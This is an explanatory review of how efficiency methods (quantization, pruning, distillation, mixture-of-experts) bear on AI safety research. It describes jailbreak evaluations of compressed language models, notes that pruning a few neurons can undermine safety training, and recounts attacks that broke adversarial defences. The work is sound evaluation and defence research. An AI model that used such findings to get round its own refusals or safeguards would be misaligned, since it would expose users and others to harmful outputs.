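# How efficiency research and safety research borrow each other's findings

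## What efficiency research and safety research measure

Efficiency research in machine learning tries to lower the compute, memory or time a model needs for a given performance. Safety research tries to make models understandable, controllable and hard to misuse. Both fields work largely on language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each field has used the other's methods and results, but whether a result still holds in the other field depends largely on what the original study measured.

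Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the small language model phi-2 before and after 4-bit quantization. A score for the quality of its answers rose by 3 points, while its refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declined, fell by 55 points. A developer who looked only at the quality score would have had no reason not to release the 4-bit version. The loss was far smaller in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), where 4-bit versions of a Gemma and a Llama model gave safe answers at rates between 0.7 points above and 4.6 points below the originals.

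### What counts as success

During training, efficiency researchers track the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. After training, they measure accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and weigh it against latency, memory and energy, the quantities Gholami, Kim and colleagues (2021) name in *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference*. A method succeeds if these fall and accuracy stays about the same.

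In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) define two standards for how closely a compressed model must match the original. A compressed model is "task-lossless" if its benchmark accuracy stays within the original's run-to-run variation, which they achieve with as few as 3.3 bits per parameter (a parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers learned in training). The stricter standard, "distribution-lossless", compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. At every position in a sample text, they take the smaller of the two probabilities for each of the likeliest tokens and add these up, then average the sums over all positions. The average must be at least 0.99, which takes 5 to 6 bits per parameter. Their compressed models run 1.7 to 3.7 times as fast as the 16-bit originals.

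The stricter standard is closer to what a safety researcher would want because it covers everything the model might write next, not only the right answers to test questions. But it is still an average, so a large change at one position barely affects it. Suppose the original model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1 as the first word of a reply, and the compressed model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The overlap at that position is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the two models agree perfectly at the other 99 positions, the average is 0.995 and the compressed model passes, even though it will now usually comply with a request that the original usually refused.

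Safety researchers try to measure that sort of change directly. Kadadekar's tests cover refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. The results are less exact than a count of gigabytes because another language model decides whether each answer is a refusal. When Kadadekar had a second model relabel 11,470 answers, the two agreed on about 90% of them. A high refusal rate is also not enough by itself, because a model that refused every request would score perfectly.

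How understandable a model's internals are is even harder to measure. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) look for circuits, which are small parts of a network that carry out one behaviour. They count the connections in each circuit and treat those with fewer connections as easier to understand, though they acknowledge that size is only a proxy. A circuit must also be faithful, meaning that the explanation it gives matches what the whole model computes, and a short explanation can fail that test as easily as a long one.

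### Making a model smaller

Most quantization works like a ruler with few marks. The engineer takes the range of values to cover, from α to β, and a number of bits b, and Gholami and colleagues give the distance between marks as

S = (β − α) / (2^b − 1).

The step size S is the range of the weights divided by 2^b − 1, where b is the number of bits. It is sometimes approximated as the range divided by 2^b, which is nearly the same when b is large. The computer divides each weight by S, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores only that number. Multiplying it by S gives an approximation of the original weight. If the weights run from −0.8 to 1.2, 4 bits give 16 possible values, and S is 2.0 / 15, or about 0.133. A weight of 0.50 becomes 3.75, which is rounded to 4 and converted back to 0.533. With 8 bits, S would be about 0.008 and the error would be much smaller.

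The rounding error is at most half a step (*A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, 2021), so anything that widens the range makes every weight less exact. If a single weight in the example were 12, the step would grow to about 0.85, and every weight within 0.43 of zero would be rounded to zero. Where the marks are placed also matters. A symmetric ruler, centred on zero, would have to run from −1.2 to 1.2 to cover the original weights, wasting the marks below −0.8. Helcig and colleagues calculate that this alone raises the expected squared error in a layer's output by 44%. They also found that the extra changed tokens barely affect benchmark averages, so the averages are less useful to anyone who cares which tokens changed than to anyone compressing a model.

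Pruning deletes weights or whole units from a network, usually those whose removal does the least harm to its output. According to Gholami and colleagues, unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights wherever they sit, can take out most of them with little loss of accuracy, but it leaves scattered zeros that ordinary chips cannot easily use to run faster. They add that structured pruning removes whole blocks, so the remaining arithmetic stays regular and fast, but accuracy often suffers when much of the network is removed.

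In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". In the classic version, the student learns the teacher's probabilities and not just its top answer. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.7, "lynx" 0.25 and "truck" 0.05, the student can learn that "lynx" is a more reasonable mistake than "truck", which it couldn't learn from the label "cat" alone. The student copies the behaviour that the chosen examples bring out, but it isn't guaranteed to pick up behaviour absent from them.

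### Mixture-of-experts models

Quantization, pruning and distillation all shrink a model. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model stays large but uses only a small part of its weights for each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them. Some of the MoE model's layers hold many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sparse form of this design at Google.

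The router multiplies the token's internal representation by a matrix of learned weights to get one score per expert, and keeps only the k highest scores. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and k = 2. The layer keeps experts 1 and 2, which have the highest scores. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each of their scores, giving 7.39 and 2.72, then divides each result by their total to get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 outputs 4 and expert 2 outputs −2, the layer passes on 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × (−2), or about 2.4. In a real model, each output is a long list of numbers. All of the saving in computation comes from not running experts 3 and 4.

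In a language-modelling test, Shazeer and colleagues gave one model 4,096 experts but ran only 4 per input, and it had 24% lower perplexity than models that did about the same amount of arithmetic. They also had to add a penalty to the training objective because the router kept sending inputs to the same few experts. The penalty pushes the router to spread the work evenly, regardless of what the experts have learned.

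### Three kinds of sparsity

A model has weight sparsity when most of its weights are exactly zero, whatever the input. In the sparsest models Gao and colleagues trained, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Activation sparsity concerns units rather than the connections between them. Most units are inactive on any input, though a different set may be active on the next. Real models often have this property only approximately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts of a 35-billion-parameter MoE model to zero on each pass. The loss rose by 2.9%, so those activations were mostly dispensable, even though they had not been zero.

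Routing sparsity is the share of experts active per token, and a lower share means sparser routing. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, activates 16 of its 896 experts (1.8%) for each token, according to the company's announcement *Kimi K3开放日* (2026). The weights inside those 16 experts can all be nonzero.

Researchers do not agree on what to call different kinds of sparsity. Gao and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing their sparsity with that of MoE models, which they class as "weight-dense" because almost all the weights are nonzero. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2026) uses "weight sparsity" for the choice of a few experts per token, which is the meaning that Gao and colleagues exclude. A table in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) lists the same property under "activation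 sparsity", measured as total experts divided by active ones, so a model running 4 of 64 experts scores 16 and a higher number means sparser. Someone who read in one paper that weight sparsity makes circuits easier to follow, and in another that MoE models are weight-sparse, could conclude that MoE models have circuits that are easier to follow, though neither paper offers any evidence for this.

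### Superposition

Much interpretability work starts from the idea of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by overlapping them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to fit five artificial concepts into two dimensions. When the concepts occurred all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. This overlap causes interference, in which one concept's activity looks like faint activity of its neighbours. But rare concepts seldom occur together, so they seldom clash, and the network can filter out much of the faint noise. Larger networks have far more room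 for superposition because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to this account, superposition makes many units polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers would prefer monosemantic units, which respond to only one. The account also treats superposition as a form of compression, in which a small network roughly imitates a larger and sparser one.

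Researchers dispute how far this describes real language models. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that researchers train to separate overlapping concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. The 1%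 figure is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because the theory itself requires unrelated concepts to coincide rarely. The other two findings are stronger evidence, at least against the assumption that neurons can't be interpreted one by one.

### What one field can take from the other

The easiest thing to borrow is a method. Gao and colleagues use pruning to isolate the part of a model that performs one task, rather than to make the model more efficient. Conclusions from a method's original use don't carry over when it is borrowed, so researchers have to test it again for the new purpose.

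Researchers can also borrow an empirical fact. For example, a model's performance barely drops when most of its weak activations are removed. This could interest an engineer looking for arithmetic to skip, and Tigges and colleagues use it as evidence that neurons are readable. The fact is true in both settings, but the inference drawn from it needs checking.

Analogies are riskier. The word "expert", for example, suggests a specialist in a subject, so people may easily expect to tell what an MoE model is doing from the experts it uses.

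Finally, authors can justify their work with the other field's reasons for caring about it. Elhage and colleagues, for example, remark that their work might suggest a theory of why MoE models perform well. Such remarks are not results, but they are easy to make and sometimes fruitful.

Whatever the authors have borrowed, four questions help to decide whether the claim still holds.

1. Do researchers still measure the same quantity after the move? Phi-2's quality score was accurate. It was simply not a measurement of refusal.

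2. Does the mechanism behind the first result also produce the second? An MoE layer saves arithmetic because most experts do not run, and it would save just as much if the experts had divided the work in a way no human could follow. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, accordingly treat the efficiency of these models as well understood and the specialization of their experts as an open problem.

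3. Does the result hold at the scale and in the form in which companies deploy models? Kadadekar's largest models have about 7 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a larger model with 116.8 billion, of which 5.1 billion are active per token, and with its expert weights stored at 4.25 bits each. OpenAI did the later stages of training with that quantization already in place, so a test that compresses a finished dense model does not reproduce what users get.

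4. Has anyone independent tried to refute it? Goodfire's figure for dispensable activations came from one model. Within three weeks inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, had applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. In all four families of dense models the share of neurons needed per token fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, which agrees with the original claim. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. For an engineer the falling share is good news, while a person trying to read the model has twenty times as many neurons to get through.

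## Distillation, quantization and pruning presented as defences

By 2015 researchers knew that neural networks that classify images are easy to fool. An attacker can alter a photograph of a car so slightly that a person still sees a car but the network classifies it as a cat. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It used distillation, an efficiency method in which a small student network is usually trained to imitate a larger teacher. They made the student as large as the teacher because their aim was "resilience instead of compression".

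### Defensive distillation

An image classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and distillation adds a constant T, the temperature:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_l e^(z_l / T)

Here z_i is the logit for label i, and the sum runs over all the labels. If three labels have logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At a temperature of 20 they are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. A high temperature therefore brings the probabilities much closer together without changing their order.

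In defensive distillation, an engineer trains a network at a high temperature and relabels the training images with the probabilities it outputs. The engineer then trains a second network on these labels at the same temperature, and resets the temperature to 1 for deployment.

Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a smoother model, meaning one whose answers change little when the input changes little. First, a badly written 7 that looks like a 1 might get probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training on those probabilities pushes a network less towards complete confidence than training on the label "7". Second, attackers usually find adversarial examples by following the gradient, which measures how much each probability would change if a pixel changed slightly. The gradient contains the factor 1/T, where T is the temperature, so for fixed logits a higher temperature makes the gradient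 smaller. Papernot and colleagues expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

Distillation appeared to be an excellent defence. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary network and 0.45% of the time against one distilled at a temperature of 100. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 points, and some gradients shrank by a factor of 10^30. Papernot and colleagues argued that the defence would not start an arms race, since they could not see how an attacker who knew about it would adapt. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked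 against a second, faster attack.

That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that an adapted version of the original attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled network and 86% against an ordinary one. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but the results left little reason to think distillation had helped.

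The mistake in the argument for defensive distillation was to assume fixed logits. During training, softmax divides the logits by the temperature T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner measured an average logit size of 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the one distilled at a temperature of 100. The logits stay this large when the temperature is set back to 1. If the right label's logit is 5 higher than a wrong label's, the wrong label gets a probability of about 0.7%. If it is 500 higher, the probability is about 10^−217, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient shrinks along with that probability and usually becomes zero too. The attacks then in use relied on the gradient, so they failed even though the adversarial examples were still there. Papernot and colleagues had explained their network's robustness by the enormous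 fall in gradients, but that fall was mostly a matter of numerical scale.

A longer paper by Carlini and Wagner, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed in August 2016. They built three stronger attacks, all of which succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no relation between the temperature and the size of the alteration needed to fool them (a correlation of −0.05). On CIFAR-10, the average alteration, measured as a distance between images, was still larger for distilled networks (0.60) than for ordinary ones (0.33). The fast attack that Papernot and McDaniel had tested also kept failing after a correction for the larger logits, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. These differences did not make distillation an adequate defence, because a defence has to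 stop the best attack available.

The apparent protection came from the temperature, through its side effect on the logits, and the original results already hinted at this. Distillation alone gave almost no protection, even against the old attack. When Papernot and colleagues distilled at a temperature of 1, which keeps the softened labels but removes the scaling, the attack still succeeded 91% of the time on digits. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded more often than against the ordinary network.

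According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), members of the original team later published a revised version meant to get round this problem. The tutorial also cites a test on text-processing networks in which distillation had little or no effect on robustness.

### The wider problem of hidden gradients

Defensive distillation turned out to be one case of a common failure, in which a defence seems robust because it makes the gradient useless to an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using only the access the defenders had allowed for.

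Two of the seven defences closely resemble efficiency methods. One, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of a network's units each time it runs. The original evaluation used only an attack that takes a single step along the gradient, which is a poor test because the gradient changes with every random choice. An attack that accounted for the randomness lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

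Thermometer encoding replaces the brightness of each pixel with one of a few levels, much as quantization would. A rounded value stays flat between two levels and then jumps, so its gradient is useless almost everywhere. Its inventors reported 80% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training, which trains a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone keeps about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network easier to fool.

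Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient obfuscation. Two of them are that attacks built on a different network work better than attacks with full access to the target, and that an attacker who can change the image without limit still fails to fool the network. They cautioned that these signs might not catch every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complained that researchers were treating the list as a sufficient test. A more demanding standard, which Athalye and colleagues also recommended, is to have someone who knows exactly how the finished defence works design an attack against it.

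### Defensive quantization

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that quantization made image networks more vulnerable to attack, although it had seemed a plausible defence because rounding should erase small disturbances. They rounded the activations, the values that pass from layer to layer, in two networks. With 5 bits, both networks kept their accuracy on ordinary images, but under a simple one-step attack they were 25.3 and 9.2 points less accurate than their unrounded versions.

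Rounding activations to whole numbers can remove an attack's disturbance or enlarge it. If an attack moves an activation from 3.2 to 3.4, both values round to 3 and the disturbance disappears. If it moves the activation to 3.6, the result rounds to 4, and a disturbance of 0.4 becomes a disturbance of 1. Lin and colleagues measured this effect after the first layer of a network with 3-bit activations. Rounding reduced the disturbance when the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, but enlarged it once the limit passed about 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. Such tests commonly set the limit at 8.

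The problem is worse in deeper networks. A layer has a Lipschitz constant k if the distance between two outputs is never more than k times the distance between the inputs that produced them. These constants multiply from layer to layer, so in a network of 28 layers with a constant of 1.2 each, a disturbance could grow by a factor of up to 1.2^28, or about 165. A tiny change to the image can therefore become large enough in the later layers for rounding to enlarge it further.

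Lin and colleagues' remedy was to stop the growth, so that disturbances stay in the range where rounding removes them. They added a penalty to the training objective:

(β / 2) × Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the penalty's strength. When WᵀW equals I, the penalty is zero and the layer can rotate its input but not stretch it.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of one of their networks on CIFAR-10 under the one-step attack. The second row uses the strongest penalty in that comparison.

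| Training | Unrounded | 1 bit | 3 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.3 | 9.0 | 14.1 | 30.2 |
| With the penalty | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 |

The penalty fixed the damage that quantization had done. But most of the improvement over the original network came from the penalty itself, which alone raised accuracy from 39.3% to 49.1%. Rounding then added 2.7 points at the best number of bits, or 1.8 on average over the five settings tested. Lin and colleagues wrote that fewer bits give better protection because coarser rounding removes larger disturbances. Their figures fit this for the weakest penalty, but not for the strongest, where 5 bits did best.

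The researchers accounted for hidden gradients. The rounding step has no useful gradient, so their attacks used a substitute. They also retested an earlier quantization defence and found that it fell short. Its network had 71% accuracy under direct attack but only 62% under attacks built on another network, which is a warning sign of hidden gradients because direct attacks should normally be stronger.

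Defensive quantization did less well on harder tests. Against an attack that takes many small steps, the ordinary network kept 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the quantized one kept 4%. When the many-step attack was generated on another network, the defence lowered accuracy from 64% to 50%, although the paper says that it "consistently improves" robustness to such attacks. On a dataset of house numbers, it raised accuracy slightly, from 58% to 60%. The method helped more when added to adversarial training, where it raised accuracy under the many-step attack from 43% to 50% on CIFAR-10 and from 30% to 47% on the house numbers. Those experiments do not separate the effect of rounding from that of the penalty.

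Efficiency arguably gained more than safety did. With 1-bit activations and no attack, the ordinary network reached 42.0% accuracy, while the one trained with the penalty reached 95.8%. The penalty keeps activations within a narrower range, which makes them easier to round. Researchers have kept testing whether quantized image networks resist attacks, for instance in the benchmark *RobustMQ* (2023), while tests of quantized language models more often measure refusal, as Kadadekar's do.

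### Pruning as protection

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, reported that pruning could make chat models refuse more jailbreak prompts, with no further training. They used a method called Wanda, which gives each weight the score

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where W_ij is the weight and ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of the input that it multiplies. For each output of a layer, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 10 scores 1, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first.

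Hasan and colleagues pruned 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention-layer weights in three 7-billion-parameter models: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They wrote 225 harmful requests, on subjects from misinformation to drug use, and put each one into ten jailbreak templates, which made 2,250 prompts. They then trained a version of GPT-3.5 to classify the answers. Only outright refusals counted as safe, so even a clumsy attempt to help counted as a successful jailbreak.

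LLaMA-2 Chat refused most often at 20% pruning, with an average rise of 8.5% across the five categories of request, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, which often failed to refuse anything, hardly improved. LLaMA-2 Chat was the safest of the three before pruning and the only one trained with human feedback to refuse harmful requests, so pruning seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse.

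Sorting errors could account for part of such a modest rise. The GPT-3.5 judge made no mistakes on 59 validation examples, but a judge with a 5% error rate would have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same. Jailbreak answers are particularly hard to judge automatically. In *UniComp* (2026), a benchmark of compressed language models, a different automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 61.5% of answers in the jailbreak test, partly because it marked refusals in altered spelling as harmful.

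The two additional tests in *Pruning for Protection* provide weak support. In the first, Hasan and colleagues put requests from AdvBench, a public collection, into the same templates. The unpruned LLaMA-2 already refused 5,699 of 5,720, which left almost no room for improvement, and the 20% version refused 5,706. In the second, they tried an automated attack on ten requests. It succeeded four times against the original model and never against the 30% version, a difference they called statistically significant (p = 0.03). Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives about 0.09 for the same counts. The attack also succeeded four times against each of the 20% and 40% versions, so the result for the 30% version looks more like luck.

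Hasan and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularization, meaning that pruning stops the model from fitting the quirks of its training data too closely. Pruning 20% of the weights barely reduced the model's general abilities, lowering its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 48.3% to 47.5%. The model's attention also became more concentrated. More of the attention from the words of the harmful request went to other words in the request, and less went to the surrounding template. This effect peaked at 20% pruning, as did refusals. That fits the explanation, but Hasan and colleagues did not test whether changing the attention alone would change refusals. They also found that pruning the model's other layers, or all of them, helped less, so the benefit depends on which weights are removed.

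The method does little to compress the model. The attention layers hold about a third of LLaMA-2's weights, so pruning 20% of those weights removes roughly 6% of the model and barely speeds it up on ordinary chips. An engineer who wanted a much smaller or faster model would prune further, into the range where it refused less often.

Later work mostly found that ordinary pruning harms safety. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) covers the same pruning levels, 10% and 20%, but with a simpler method that deletes the smallest weights regardless of their inputs. It reports that this "severely destabilizes" safety training, to a degree that depends on how the developer trained the model. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) pruned three models by 30%, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Protecting the parts that matter for refusal led to refusal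 rates up to 50% higher than with the ordinary version of the same method.

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small models. Their safety score rewards a model for refusing unsafe requests and for answering harmless ones. After a correction for guessing, the models kept between 29% and 64% of their original safety scores. Safety was still among the abilities that survived best, while arithmetic fell to 7% or less in every model. None of these studies repeats the 2024 experiment exactly, so they do not refute its result for LLaMA-2 Chat, but they make it unwise to expect the same result from another model or pruning method.

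The harm may arise partly because refusal depends on few parts of a model. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) build on evidence that an attacker can undermine a model's safety training by pruning a few neurons. They train models to rely less on a few components for refusal, rather than pruning them for protection. In tests on four models, this training reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90%.

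Pruning can still improve safety if researchers choose which weights to remove for that purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing weights linked to unsafe answers raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tests similar pruning against a jailbreak in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Harmful answers became rarer, and refusals rose in models with safety training but fell in models without it, which agrees with the 2024 finding that the starting model matters. In both papers, the benefit comes from knowing which weights to delete, and any reduction in model size is a by-product.

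Researchers have since tried the same approach on prompts. Prompt compression normally saves computation by deleting words that add little information. *SecurityLingua* (2025) adapts it to remove the padding in a jailbreak prompt and expose the request underneath. Deleting words does contribute directly to the defence here, although *SecurityLingua* had to choose words by whether they reveal the user's intention instead of how informative they are.

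## Quantized models that keep their quality scores but refuse less

Engineers store language models' weights in 4 bits because this makes the models only slightly worse at ordinary work. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that compressing Llama-2-7B-Chat with a common 4-bit method lowered its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 6.65 to 6.51. But a compressed model can keep its quality scores and still refuse fewer harmful requests. Developers will miss this if they test only quality and assume that a model that still writes and reasons well also still refuses. They might assume so because training a model to refuse alters the same weights that hold everything else it has learned.

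### A test of the shortcut

Kadadekar, who found that phi-2's refusal rate fell 55 points while its quality score rose, tested this reasoning on 51 combinations of a model and a number format. The six models come from four families (Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen) and have between 1.2 and 7.6 billion parameters. Forty combinations use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers, at settings from 16 bits down to about 2. The other eleven use AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods common on graphics cards. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for each error. AWQ rescales the weights so that those multiplying large activations lose less precision in rounding.

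Kadadekar tested each version's quality on 735 prompts for tasks such as summarizing, answering questions and writing code. The main measure, BERTScore, compares the meaning of the words in an answer with the meaning of those in a reference answer. Two other measures scored shared word sequences and coherence. The safety tests used a separate set of 468 prompts: 100 plainly harmful requests, 120 jailbreaks, 50 questions that tend to elicit a common falsehood and 198 that tend to elicit a social stereotype.

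A compressed model counts as a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate is at least 10 points below the baseline's but its BERTScore is no more than 2 points below. It is a near case if its BERTScore is instead more than 2 and up to 5 points below. The baseline is the 16-bit version of the model, or the 8-bit version for the two largest models. The rule leaves out models whose quality collapses along with their refusals, because an ordinary quality check would catch those.

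Nine compressed models met the rule and one came near it. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ versions, whose refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. The other four AWQ and GPTQ versions also refused less, but their quality fell enough to give a warning. The 5-, 6- and 8-bit GGUF versions hardly changed, with refusal rates moving by no more than 2.7 points when an AI judge counted the refusals.

The number of bits does not explain the difference. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from the research project behind Kadadekar's paper, reports that the smallest Llama model refused 93.6% of harmful prompts before compression, 90.5% in 4-bit GGUF and 25.5% in GPTQ. A GGUF version with only 3.5 bits per weight still refused 80%. GPTQ and AWQ ignore safety when they choose what to preserve, but this does not explain the difference either, because GGUF does the same.

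### Why an average over models misleads

The relation between quality and refusal differs from model to model. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) gives the correlation between BERTScore and refusal rate for each model separately. Across the compressed versions of the smaller Qwen model it is +0.94, so a drop in quality is a good warning that refusals have dropped too. For phi-2 it is −0.69, so the versions with better scores tended to refuse less. Pooling all six models gives +0.13, which looks like almost no relation and describes neither model. Statisticians call this sort of problem Simpson's paradox. A developer who relied on the pooled figure would ignore a useful warning in Qwen and miss that a better score in phi-2 might be a bad sign.

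Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways, and in every pairing the correlation was positive for at least one of the six models and negative for at least one other. Chance alone could produce nearly the same result. Each model contributes fewer than ten compressed versions, so many of the correlations could easily have had the opposite sign. If the signs were coin tosses, all six models would agree in only one pairing out of 32 on average, and about 35 of the 36 pairings would be split. The result is therefore compatible with quality and refusal being unrelated in most models. It still counts against using quality scores as a shortcut for judging safety, because the shortcut needs a dependable relation between the two.

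### An internal signal that did not change

Kadadekar also looked for signs of the damage inside the models. Researchers can compute a model's "refusal direction" by comparing its average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. In every AWQ and GPTQ version, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's, which puts the two within about 14 degrees of each other. Versions that had lost most of their refusals kept the direction about as well as the others.

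One possible reason is that the measurement covers only where the direction points. A harmful request might move the compressed model less far along that direction, or later layers might respond less to it. Kadadekar suggests testing the first possibility but has not done so. Neurons that react differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true in versions that kept refusing. A safety researcher who checked only these internal measurements would therefore have missed the drop in refusals, as would an engineer who checked only quality.

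The models' wording was more informative, because versions that refused less also began their refusals in more varied ways and wrote longer ones. Kadadekar combined four such changes into a screening score, which flagged all ten cases and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions. But Kadadekar chose the features and cut-offs using those same 45 versions. The score also requires the model's answers to harmful requests, and anyone who has those answers can count the refusals directly.

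### How much of the fall is real

The change in wording matters because it can affect the study's headline figures. Kadadekar names an AI judge, Google's gemma3:12b, as the main source of safety labels, but the headline losses are identical to those Banterhearts lists as keyword counts. The keyword search looks for about 15 typical phrases and can miss a refusal as ordinary as "I can't". It gave the Mistral baseline a refusal rate of 23.6%, compared with 91.3% from the AI judge.

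Banterhearts sets the two counts side by side for eight of the ten cases. All changes are in percentage points.

| Model and format | BERTScore | Refusals (keywords) | Refusals (AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
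| phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 2-bit GGUF (near case) | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

By the AI judge's count, phi-2's refusal rate fell from 70% to 42%, about half the drop in the keyword count. The three GGUF cases no longer reach the 10-point threshold. Kadadekar reports that a second AI judge changed none of the ten classifications, which is hard to reconcile with these three cases. The documents also give different figures for the largest AI-judged drops, which are 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ in the paper.

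Counting refusals by keyword also produces a case that the study left out. By that count, the 4-bit GGUF version of Llama 3.2 3B had a refusal rate exactly 10 points lower than the unquantized model's, and its BERTScore fell by only 0.9, so it should be a tenth "hidden danger" under the published rule. By the AI judge's scoring, however, both versions refused every harmful prompt.

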